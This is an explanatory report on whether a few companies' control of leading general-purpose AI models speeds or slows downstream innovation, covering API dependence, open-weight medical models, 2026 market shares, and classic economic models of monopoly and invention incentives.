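# Does concentrated control of general-purpose AI speed up or slow down downstream innovation?

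## What does it mean to control general-purpose AI, and what counts as downstream innovation?

Control of general-purpose AI is concentrated when a few companies decide who may use the strongest models, on what terms and for what purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of these companies. Many start-ups, hospitals, software firms and laboratories build products and do research with models they did not make and usually cannot copy. Whether this speeds up or slows down invention is a recent case of an old dispute in economics, which goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's defence of large firms in 1942 and Kenneth Arrow's case for competition in 1962.

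### Renting a model or holding a copy

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The maker sets these numbers through training, which means running huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Many older AI systems did one job, such as finding fractures on X-rays. A general-purpose AI model is a large model that people can adapt to many jobs. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, similarly defines it as a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into many different products. "Foundation model" means the same thing. The term "general-purpose AI" echoes "general-purpose technology", an older term economists use for things like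 steam, electricity and computing that spread across many industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

A ten-person start-up whose software records medical consultations and drafts notes for patients' files cannot train a leading model itself. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, explains that training costs a great deal up front while serving each additional user costs very little, so a supplier's average cost keeps falling as it grows. The start-up therefore pays to use another company's model through an API (application programming interface). After each consultation, its software sends the transcript over the internet to computers running the model, which return a draft note. The model's owner charges by the amount of text, and the start-up never receives the model's weights.

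According to OpenAI (2026), thousands of organisations have set up its API for use under HIPAA, the US law on patient privacy. Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI are among them, with products that include automated clinical notes and appointment scheduling. All of them are dependent developers, because their products rely on a model that someone else owns.

The start-up could instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can run without the maker's continuing permission. Google publishes a medical family of these, MedGemma. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) lists what a developer gains over using an API: patient data can stay on the hospital's own machines, the developer can retrain the model on its own cases, and the model stays as it was when downloaded. The last of these matters in medicine because if a hospital spends months testing a tool and the owner then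 updates the model behind it, the doctors are no longer using quite the tool that the hospital tested.

Open-weight models can also perform well. Golden and Pilgrim reported that one MedGemma model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 87.7% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. That was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of the time, at about a tenth of the running cost. On 3 December 2026, Mohta and Golden (2026) announced a successor in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, intended for clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, described it as a model for reading health records and medical literature.

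A developer keeps some control over a model after others download it. The Decoder reported in *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* that Google's licence for an earlier version of MedGemma allows direct use in diagnosis or treatment only with approval as a medical device. Google also decides whether to publish another version. But it can't slow down or switch off a copy already on a hospital's server.

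Here, "upstream" means making the model, and "downstream" means everything that people build or discover with it. The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a company that puts a model into an AI system, including a model's owner that does this with its own model. A biologist who uses a rented model to plan an experiment is not a downstream provider under the Act, but the work is still downstream as defined here. Downstream innovation is a kind of follow-on innovation, the economists' term for inventions that build on an earlier one, and some of it comes from the model owners themselves.

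### What an owner can do to its customers

An owner has five main ways to exercise control over the note-taking start-up.

1. It can change the price. The start-up probably charges doctors a flat monthly fee, so a higher price per unit of text comes out of its own margin.
2. It can refuse or withdraw access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access when it merely suspects a violation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Read literally, a term like that grows wider every time the owner enters a new field.
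3. It can limit quality or permitted uses. The owner can serve some customers more slowly, accept less text at a time from them, or hold back new features. It can also ban a purpose outright or attach conditions to it.
4. It can enter the customer's market. The announcement in which OpenAI named Abridge and Ambience as API customers also launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can use to draft discharge summaries and clinical letters. In OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published that November, the company offered agents that click and type their way through hospital software. It sold them through the API and through its own clinical products at once, and it listed Abridge and Ambience as collaborators. OpenAI is supplier, partner and potential rival to the same firms.
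5. It can buy the customer, or another firm in the customer's field. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI acquires healthcare startup Torch to build out ChatGPT Health* put the reported price of Torch, which brought together lab results, medication lists and recordings of doctor visits, at around $100 million. Whether Torch had itself rented OpenAI's models is unclear.

Refusal and poor service do the most damage when the owner also competes downstream, because it may win the business that its customer loses. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or degrades an input that its downstream rivals need. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) argue that foreclosure in AI would usually take the form of small, lasting differences in speed, error rates and features, rather than an open refusal or a price rise. Outsiders could hardly see these differences, and the owner could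 attribute them to capacity limits or safety.

The essay proposes a way to look for such differences. An auditor would compare the response times and refusal rates of the owner's product with those of outside customers, holding region, load and service tier constant. A gap of more than about 15% that lasted a week, with no documented reason, would count as a warning. Even then, the cause could be innocent, since an owner's product may run faster because it sits closer to the model. The essay offers an argument and a proposal but no measurements of any actual company, so it is not evidence that owners behave this way.

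### Few suppliers, much power

Concentration, control and contestability are different things, though people often use the first two terms interchangeably. Concentration is how few suppliers there are and what share of the market each has. Control is what a supplier can decide for those who depend on it. Contestability is how easily a better rival could win the leader's customers.

A supplier can have power over its customers without having a monopoly. Suppose four companies sell models of equal quality, and a start-up has tuned its instructions to one model and put its tool through a six-month hospital trial on it. Switching would mean repeating the trial, so the start-up will accept a higher price or the loss of a feature as long as the harm is smaller than the cost of switching. If a single company instead served nine in ten customers, but each could leave in an afternoon, the market would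 be far more concentrated, yet the supplier would have much less room to raise prices or drop features.

Developers can protect themselves by multi-homing, which means using several suppliers at once so that any of them can be replaced. Software that routes each request to one of several models makes this easier. A formal economic model with the same main title as Besanson and Celani's essay, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), covers a single supplier that also competes with its API customers. According to the paper, the supplier has less reason to degrade service where customers can easily switch to a substitute. The model fits best where a product depends on one supplier's particular features.

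Counting models can also make the market look more competitive than it is. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that several models may run on the same company's cloud or need the same company's chips, so a start-up with three model suppliers may still have a single point of failure. Access can also change over time. Besanson and Celani mention a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which an owner gives generous access until customers have built around its model, then tightens the terms.

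The Brookings paper takes concentration more or less as given, because training costs push the market towards one or a few suppliers. It advises regulators to keep the market contestable and to consider regulating the leading suppliers somewhat like public utilities. On that view, the number of suppliers matters less than whether competitive pressure or regulation constrains them.

### Pace, diversity and safety

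"More innovation" can mean several things, and control may increase some while reducing others. Pace is how many inventions arrive and how soon. Diversity is how many different people, methods and problems are involved. If fifty start-ups all use the same model to write clinical notes, the field is fast but narrow. Safety is whether research avoids causing serious harm or enabling others to cause it.

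One rule can make products safer while reducing how many are launched and how many kinds of people they reach. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review a model's medical recommendation, with authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The patient must also be told that AI was involved. This barely affects the note-taking start-up, because a doctor reads each note anyway. A second start-up, which wants to answer patients' questions at night in a district with few doctors, now has to hire clinicians, so it launches later or never. The rule makes patients safer if the reviewers catch dangerous errors.

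Anthropic's automatic safeguards block some life-science requests that could serve harmful as well as useful ends, but applicants approved through its verification programme can get adjusted safeguards. That should preserve most of the pace of research at institutions that qualify. A capable researcher without an institution may find it harder to qualify, in which case the programme would improve safety but reduce the diversity of research.

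When a model's weights are open, anyone can build on it, including people no owner would have approved, but nobody can cut off a malicious user. The Brookings paper makes both points. It adds that a few dominant producers might take more care, since competitors in a race may release products sooner and spend less on safety research. It also warns that if the whole economy runs on one or two models, a single flaw affects all of it.

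Whether concentrated control speeds up or slows down innovation also depends on what it is compared with. Rented models obviously help downstream inventors compared with having no models, since the start-up could not exist if nobody had trained one. The harder comparison is with the same models under looser control or with more owners, and one objection to it is that fewer companies would have paid for the training on those terms.

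### Counting inventions

Nobody can count inventions directly, so economists count the traces that inventions leave. The note-taking start-up shows how patchy these are.

A new firm's founding appears in company registers within weeks, and its first investment soon appears in databases of venture funding, the money that investors put into young firms in return for a share of them. But counting new firms leaves out everything that hospitals and established companies invent for themselves, and it gives firms that copy existing products the same weight as firms that create new ones. Venture funding reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. It can also rise because investors hope to sell the firm to a model owner, and in that case it is weak evidence of independent innovation.

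The start-up may never apply for a patent, which gives an inventor exclusive rights for about twenty years in return for publishing how the invention works. Its advantage may lie in its data and in carefully written instructions to the model, which it would rather keep secret. Patent counts also treat a trivial improvement and a breakthrough alike. Economists correct for this by counting citations. Inventors and patent examiners list the earlier patents that a new one builds on, so a patent with many later citations probably mattered more. However, citations take years to build up, and patent offices generally publish an application only eighteen months after filing, so the best-established measures still provide almost no data on events of 2025 and 2026.

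Counts of scientific papers include discoveries that nobody patents or sells, but they miss most of what companies learn in private. A model that makes papers easier to write can also raise the count without leading to more discoveries. None of these measures tracks safety. To measure diversity, researchers have to look at how the patents, papers or firms are spread across fields and people, which a total doesn't show.

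### Separating an effect from a trend

Even a perfect count would not establish cause. Suppose a model owner launches its own clinical product, and a researcher wants to know whether this discouraged founders from starting clinical companies. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The invented figures below show new start-ups per year, with legal software as the unaffected group.

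| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical start-ups | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Legal start-ups | 30 | 46 | +16 |

A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the launch did no harm, since clinical start-ups rose by ten. But legal start-ups rose by sixteen over the same period, perhaps because models were improving for everyone. The estimated effect of the launch is 10 − 16 = −6, or six fewer clinical start-ups than there would otherwise have been. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives the general form:

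$$\text{effect} = E(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid A=1) - E(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid A=0)$$

Here $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the outcomes before and after, $A=1$ marks the affected group, and $E$ stands for the average.

The subtraction gives the true effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. Nobody can observe whether this parallel-trends assumption holds, because the launch happened. The estimate also depends on whether we assume equal growth in number or in percentage. If the two fields would have grown by the same percentage, clinical start-ups would have reached about 61 without the launch, and the estimated loss is 11.

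*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, recommends plotting the gap between the groups over the periods before the event. A steady gap makes the assumption more believable, but with little data the plot may fail to show a drift. The survey therefore also recommends reporting how far the trends could diverge before the study's conclusion failed.

Anticipation can make the method understate the harm. If founders heard rumours and stayed away a year early, the "before" figure of 40 is already too low.

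The event can also affect the comparison group. Suppose each field would have gained thirteen start-ups without the launch, but the launch led three founders to choose law over medicine. The table would look the same, and the method would give an estimated loss of six start-ups, although clinical software had lost three and the economy as a whole had lost none.

Researchers studying general-purpose AI find it unusually hard to identify an unaffected comparison group, because legal and clinical start-ups pay to use the same models. Researchers can still study one model owner's entry into one field. But concentrated control as a whole affects nearly every field at once, so much of the more convincing evidence comes from older, narrower cases in which a patent, a merger or a platform's new rule affected some inventors but not similar ones.

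## How concentrated is control of general-purpose AI in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the strongest general-purpose AI models on sale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is third with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

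Model rankings change with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, even though the model did badly at software engineering. Public rankings can also miss models that their owners hold back. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, notes that Anthropic limited its Mythos models to selected companies on cybersecurity grounds.

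Meta is well behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), though Meta also has a stronger version that this score doesn't cover. SpaceX's xAI is harder to place. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes xAI's Grok 4.5 as slightly less capable in July 2026 than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which then ranked third in the world among models.

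The gap between open-weight models and the leaders depends heavily on how one measures it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap widened from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or held-out answers, which developers can't easily tune their models to, make up 60% of the new score. Open-weight models may have gained more from the old public questions, but this is only a guess because the new tests also cover different skills. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Fable 5.2 has since extended the lead over K3.1 Pro to 19 points.

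### How spending divides

The most detailed figures on API spending come from *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. It puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, published some months earlier by the rival investor a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z invests in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives.

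Two sources without such a stake count firms rather than spending. The news report *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) counts how many of 162 firms mainly used each company's platform to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate-card and invoicing company, to find the share of Ramp's business customers that paid each supplier any amount.

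| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| a16z | Large companies' spending on models | – | 56% | – |
| Marshall | Main platform for building agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Kharazian | Businesses that pay the supplier | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |

Each of the two investors ranks the company it backs first, but they agree that the market is concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo's shares give about 4,070, and OpenAI's 56% alone gives more than 3,100. Marshall's three shares give about 1,770 before counting other platforms, so even the lowest figure is near that threshold.

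The Ramp records also give some indication of how common multi-homing is. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the share was 16% earlier in the year, up from 8% twelve months before. Paying both doesn't prove that a firm could replace one supplier with the other, because its engineers may use one and its sales team the other.

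### Why economists expected few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, revised the Brookings paper discussed earlier and kept its argument that average cost falls with sales. If training a model costs $F$ and serving each unit of text costs $c$, a supplier that sells $q$ units has an average cost of

$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs 50 cents. A company that sells a billion of these million-token units has an average cost of $1.50 per unit. A rival with a fifth of the sales has an average cost of $5.50, so it can't match the leader's price without losing money. One company could also serve the whole market at a lower total cost than two, since two would each pay for training, and a natural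 monopoly is usually defined as a market where this is true.

Economies of scope strengthen the effect. The same model can serve hospitals, law firms and programmers, so its owner spreads the $1 billion over all of them, while a company that trains a model only for hospitals has to recover the full cost from hospitals.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found fierce competition in the market in November 2024. Their 2023 draft had described a single dominant model, GPT-4, but sixteen developers had since surpassed it. The two best models were 37 points apart on a rating scale borrowed from chess, which means users would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time ($1/(1+10^{-37/400}) \approx 0.553$). When products are this similar, suppliers tend to undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer, a pattern called Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra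 thought AI prices were close to that level.

In today's price war, no company recovers the cost of training. Companies can accept that for some years if they expect to be among the survivors, so the price war could still leave very few suppliers.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, rejects the premise that training costs keep rivals out. His main example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 with a reported training cost below $6 million, compared with the billions that American companies had projected. Taboga notes that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it understates the full cost. Grogan also wrote in March 2026 that open models had reached parity for most tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Artificial Analysis measured in October. He makes a better case about scale, reporting that OpenAI trained GPT-5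 with less initial computing than GPT-4.5 and got a better model by spending more on later stages of training.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, make the same prediction as Korinek and Vipra, but their argument doesn't depend on training costs. It uses two ideas from the economist David Teece. The first is appropriability, which is how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep. They expect it to be weak in AI, since neither patents nor secrecy will keep capable rivals out for long. The second is complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to profit from an invention. If those are scarce and a few companies hold them, copying the invention doesn't help an entrant much.

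Azoulay and colleagues name six such assets: computing power, the capacity to serve models to many users, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data, and data generated by a model's users. They expect newcomers to end up building applications on other companies' models, much as app developers build on phone platforms. Taboga adds distribution, which in AI means having customers who already use the supplier's tools in their daily work.

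The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested this argument. The model was close to the frontier, yet within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Taboga also compared share prices over the three days around the release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that sells similar models and little else, lost 35%. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have cloud and consumer businesses, lost about 1%. The gap is consistent with complementary assets protecting their owners. But company earnings reports and renewed fighting between the US and Iran came in the same days, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

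### Falling prices and changing leaders

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while the OECD tracks prices across the market.

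The price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability. When DeepSeek R1 came out, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 and $40. Agents also use far more tokens per task than a person typing questions, and the OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may rise as a result. AI is getting cheaper very quickly for a start-up that needs last year's ability, but much more slowly for one that has to match rivals using the newest model.

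Falling prices are weak evidence of competition, since a monopolist whose costs were falling would usually cut prices too. Turnover among the leaders is better evidence. The OECD counts the developers that offer the best quality available at some price, and that number rose from 2 to 8 over about three years. A model usually holds such a position for only a few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The OECD also counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

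Such evidence led Küsters and Kullas (2026) to change their minds in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study from the European think tank CEP. In March 2024 they had expected one company to take most of the market for models. By January 2026 they saw real competition among several companies, but thought it might be fragile because the next generation of models would need so much capital.

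Spending, however, has since become more concentrated. According to Menlo, Anthropic and OpenAI together received 67% of API spending in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Google's share fell from 21% to 9%, even though its best model scores within a few points of the leaders. So the leading position is open to challenge, but mostly by companies already near it.

Küsters and Kullas also note that in 2025, closed models handled 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, and developers used them even when an open model was both cheaper and better. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending.

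OpenRouter's customers are unusual because developers who join a marketplace of models have already decided to shop around. Among US businesses in general, Menlo found that open-weight models had 19% of usage and 4% of spending. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms like OpenRouter, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These firms seem to use cheap models for extra work without replacing the leading suppliers.

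Sources disagree about how easily customers can switch providers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes switching costs between the two companies' models as minimal, mainly in reference to coding tools. Taboga says these costs can be high for reasons such as stored conversations, security permissions and instructions tuned to one model. But he also mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's to save several million dollars. Both sources can be right, since switching costs depend on what the customer has built.

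### Chips, clouds and the November rule

Model makers' suppliers are more concentrated than the model makers themselves. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 80% and 92%, depending on the segment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the cloud computing market in 2025. The three cloud companies also own stakes in some of their customers. Grogan reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic. If any of them gave its partner better terms on scarce chips, a new model maker might never get started.

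Cloud companies also lower barriers to entry by renting chips to firms that could never buy them, and smaller specialist clouds now compete for that business. The danger comes during shortages, when a cloud owner has to choose which customers to serve.

Model owners have also integrated downstream. Menlo estimates that annual spending on the coding agents they sell grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, out of a $34 billion coding market. The rest of that market still nearly tripled, to $10 billion.

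US export policy could now weaken Chinese developers, the main source of competition from below. They had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. From 19 November 2026, the US requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, one of these developers, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the licence requirement may not end that access completely.

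A delay at Moonshot would matter because so much open-weight use depends on it. The Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026), citing Menlo's study in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported that Chinese developers receive 89% of US business spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi models have 61%, and Meta's Llama has 7%. Azoulay and colleagues had hoped that one "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, would keep the market open by giving its models away. Chinese companies have largely taken over that role, and the US government can restrict their access to chips.

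The rule might do less damage than Moonshot fears. DeepSeek built R1 under earlier export controls, and some analysts think those limits pushed it towards cheaper methods. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, although OpenAI and Google have little reason to release anything that would undercut the models they sell access to.

### Concentration at the frontier and just below it

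Three companies have the best models, and two of them take most of the money. Their ranking changes within months, and a fourth company could still join them, though only a handful of firms can afford to try. xAI is the most likely candidate, since the share of Ramp's business customers that pay it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

Many developers make models just below the frontier, but spending on those models is about as concentrated as at the top. The squared shares of open-weight spending add up to about 4,100, almost the same as for API spending as a whole. A large share gives an open-weight developer less power over prices, though. OpenRouter lists 131 companies that run models for customers, and several often offer the same one, so Moonshot can't raise the price of a model it has already released. It still controls when the next one comes out, as Google does with MedGemma. Most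 users of the largest open-weight models also still have to rent computers, because a model like Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for the single graphics processor that runs the small medical model described earlier.

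## Does a monopolist or a competitive firm have more reason to innovate?

Each company that sells a leading model has to decide how much to spend on a better one. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether firms with market power spend more on invention than firms with many rivals. The answer depends on how much an invention would add to a firm's profit and how much the firm would lose if someone else made it first.

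### Schumpeter's defence of large firms

In *The Process of Creative Destruction*, a chapter of a book first published in 1942, Schumpeter (1950) complained that economists judged industries by their prices at a single moment. He argued that living standards rose over decades because new products, methods and kinds of organisation kept destroying old ones. In this view, the first supermarket threatens a village shop far more than another village shop does.

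Market power helps this process by letting a firm keep the reward for something new. If imitators could enter a new field instantly, nobody would pay to open it. Schumpeter therefore defended patents, secrecy, long contracts and even some high prices, which he compared to the brakes that allow a car to go faster. He also thought that large firms could borrow more easily, put more capable people in charge and pay for permanent research departments.

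Schumpeter thought that even a monopolist had to keep innovating, because the threat of a new product "disciplines before it attacks". A firm that is alone in its field therefore still behaves as though it had rivals. His example was the American car industry, where many firms competed until three had over 80% of sales. Those three avoided price wars but kept improving their cars, because any lapse would have drawn in newcomers. He also accepted that a cartel that improves nothing only raises prices, and he opposed indiscriminate trust-busting but not all regulation.

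Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, notes that venture capital now funds many small inventors, so size matters less for financing innovation than it did in 1942. The evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small newcomers and overtook much larger companies, but they did so with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. For example, suppose customers buy $Q = 100 - P$ units at a price of $P$, and an invention would cut the cost of making each unit from 60 to 40.

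With this demand, a monopolist earns the most by setting its price halfway between 100 and its unit cost. Before the invention it charges 80, sells 20 units and makes 20 on each, for a profit of 400. Afterwards it charges 70, sells 30 units and makes 30 on each, for a profit of 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it.

In a competitive industry, rivalry pushes the price down to 60. Customers buy 40 units and the producers make no profit. An inventor whose method lowers the production cost to 40 can charge these producers a royalty of up to 20 per unit, since their total cost would be no higher than before. At that royalty, the inventor earns 20 × 40 = 800.

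The monopolist gains less because it was already earning 400, and part of its new profit only replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. Society could gain more than the competitive inventor. If the price fell from 60 to 40, customers would save 800 on the units they already buy and gain another 200 from buying 20 more, for a total of 1,000. Arrow concluded that private firms tend to invest too little in invention under either market structure, especially in basic research.

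The result depends on Arrow's definition of monopoly, in which nobody can enter the monopolist's market and only the monopolist can invent. He regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers could overturn as closer to competition, so Schumpeter's anxious car makers would not count as monopolists. He also set aside the risk of copying. He granted that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value, but said this advantage had to outweigh the disincentive created by its existing profits. He also thought that a large corporation with many research projects could absorb failures, which favours size.

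### When a rival would get the invention

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, explain how Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed the comparison in 1982. Suppose a newcomer will get the invention if the monopolist doesn't. The newcomer, with costs of 40 per unit, then sells at just under 60, takes all 40 units and earns 800, while the old monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist gets the invention, it stays alone in the market and earns 900. It will therefore pay up to 900 for the invention, against the newcomer's 800, so the monopolist now has more reason to innovate.

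This is the efficiency effect. It holds when one firm alone earns more than two competing firms earn between them, which is true unless the two collude perfectly. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* describes how a monopolist that is worse at research than its rivals may still have reason to outspend them. In the example, the monopolist could spend 850 on an invention that the newcomer could make for 700 and still be better off than if the newcomer had it.

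The size of the invention matters a lot. The table extends the example to a tiny improvement that cuts the cost to 58 and a radical one that cuts it to 10.

| New unit cost | Worth to a monopolist with no threat | Worth to a newcomer | Worth to a monopolist sure to lose the market otherwise | Society's gain if the price fell from 60 to the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 41 | 80 | 441 | 82 |
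| 40 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 3,250 |

Nearly all of the 441 for the tiny improvement is the value of keeping the newcomer out. The threatened monopolist and the newcomer would pay the same for the radical improvement, because it would lower the newcomer's costs so much that the newcomer could ignore the old firm and charge the monopoly price.

A monopolist is rarely certain that a rival will succeed. If $q$ is the chance that a newcomer gets the invention when the monopolist doesn't, the monopolist's profit without it averages $400(1-q)$. The invention with a cost of 40 is then worth

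$$900 - 400(1-q) = 500 + 400q$$

The monopolist's incentive is Arrow's 500 when $q$ is 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's 900 when $q$ is 1. The monopolist outbids the newcomer once $q$ exceeds 75%. For the tiny improvement the threshold is about 10%, and for the radical one the monopolist never outbids the newcomer. So an established firm has the stronger incentive to make or buy small improvements, and a newcomer usually has the stronger incentive to make big ones.

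Arrow's example is also about making a product more cheaply, whereas AI developers mostly compete to sell better products. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both the old and new products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer that would compete against the old one, provided the new product is better. One reason is that a firm selling both products can stop the old one from undercutting the new one on price.

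### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined the two opposing forces in one model. They predicted that as competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in an upside-down U.

Each industry in the model has two firms. In some industries the firms are neck-and-neck, with equal technology. In the others a leader is one step ahead of a laggard. The leader does no research, because if it moved another step ahead, the laggard would immediately learn its previous technology and the gap would stay the same. Competition is weakest when neck-and-neck firms collude fully on price and toughest when they can't collude at all.

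Tougher competition gives neck-and-neck firms more reason to innovate, because it cuts the profit they make as equals but not the profit of a leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard makes no profit now, and tougher competition shrinks the profit it would make by catching up, so it has less reason to innovate. This is the "Schumpeterian effect".

In the paper's notation, $\pi_1$ is a leader's profit, $h$ is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone, and $\Delta$ is competition, from 0.5 for full collusion to 1 for none. The research rates of a neck-and-neck firm ($n_0$) and a laggard ($n_{-1}$) are

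$$n_0 = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi_1} - h \qquad n_{-1} = \sqrt{h^2 + n_0^2 + 2\pi_1} - h - n_0$$

The table works these out for an invention that halves production costs ($\pi_1 = 0.5$), with $h = 0.3$.

| | Full collusion | Some collusion ($\Delta = 0.75$) | No collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rate of each neck-and-neck firm | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Research rate of a laggard | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
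| Share of industries that are neck-and-neck | 42% | 33% | 27% |
| Steps forward per industry, including copying | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

The curve comes from the third row. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to break away, so many industries stay neck-and-neck, and more competition spurs them to innovate. When competition is tough, firms break away quickly, and most industries consist of a leader that doesn't innovate and a discouraged laggard. With these numbers, the total changes by only about 2%, although its parts change a great deal.

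Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations, and competition by the industry's average profit margin, with a thinner margin meaning more competition. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample. Their preferred estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin gets over a third fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin gets about 44% fewer.

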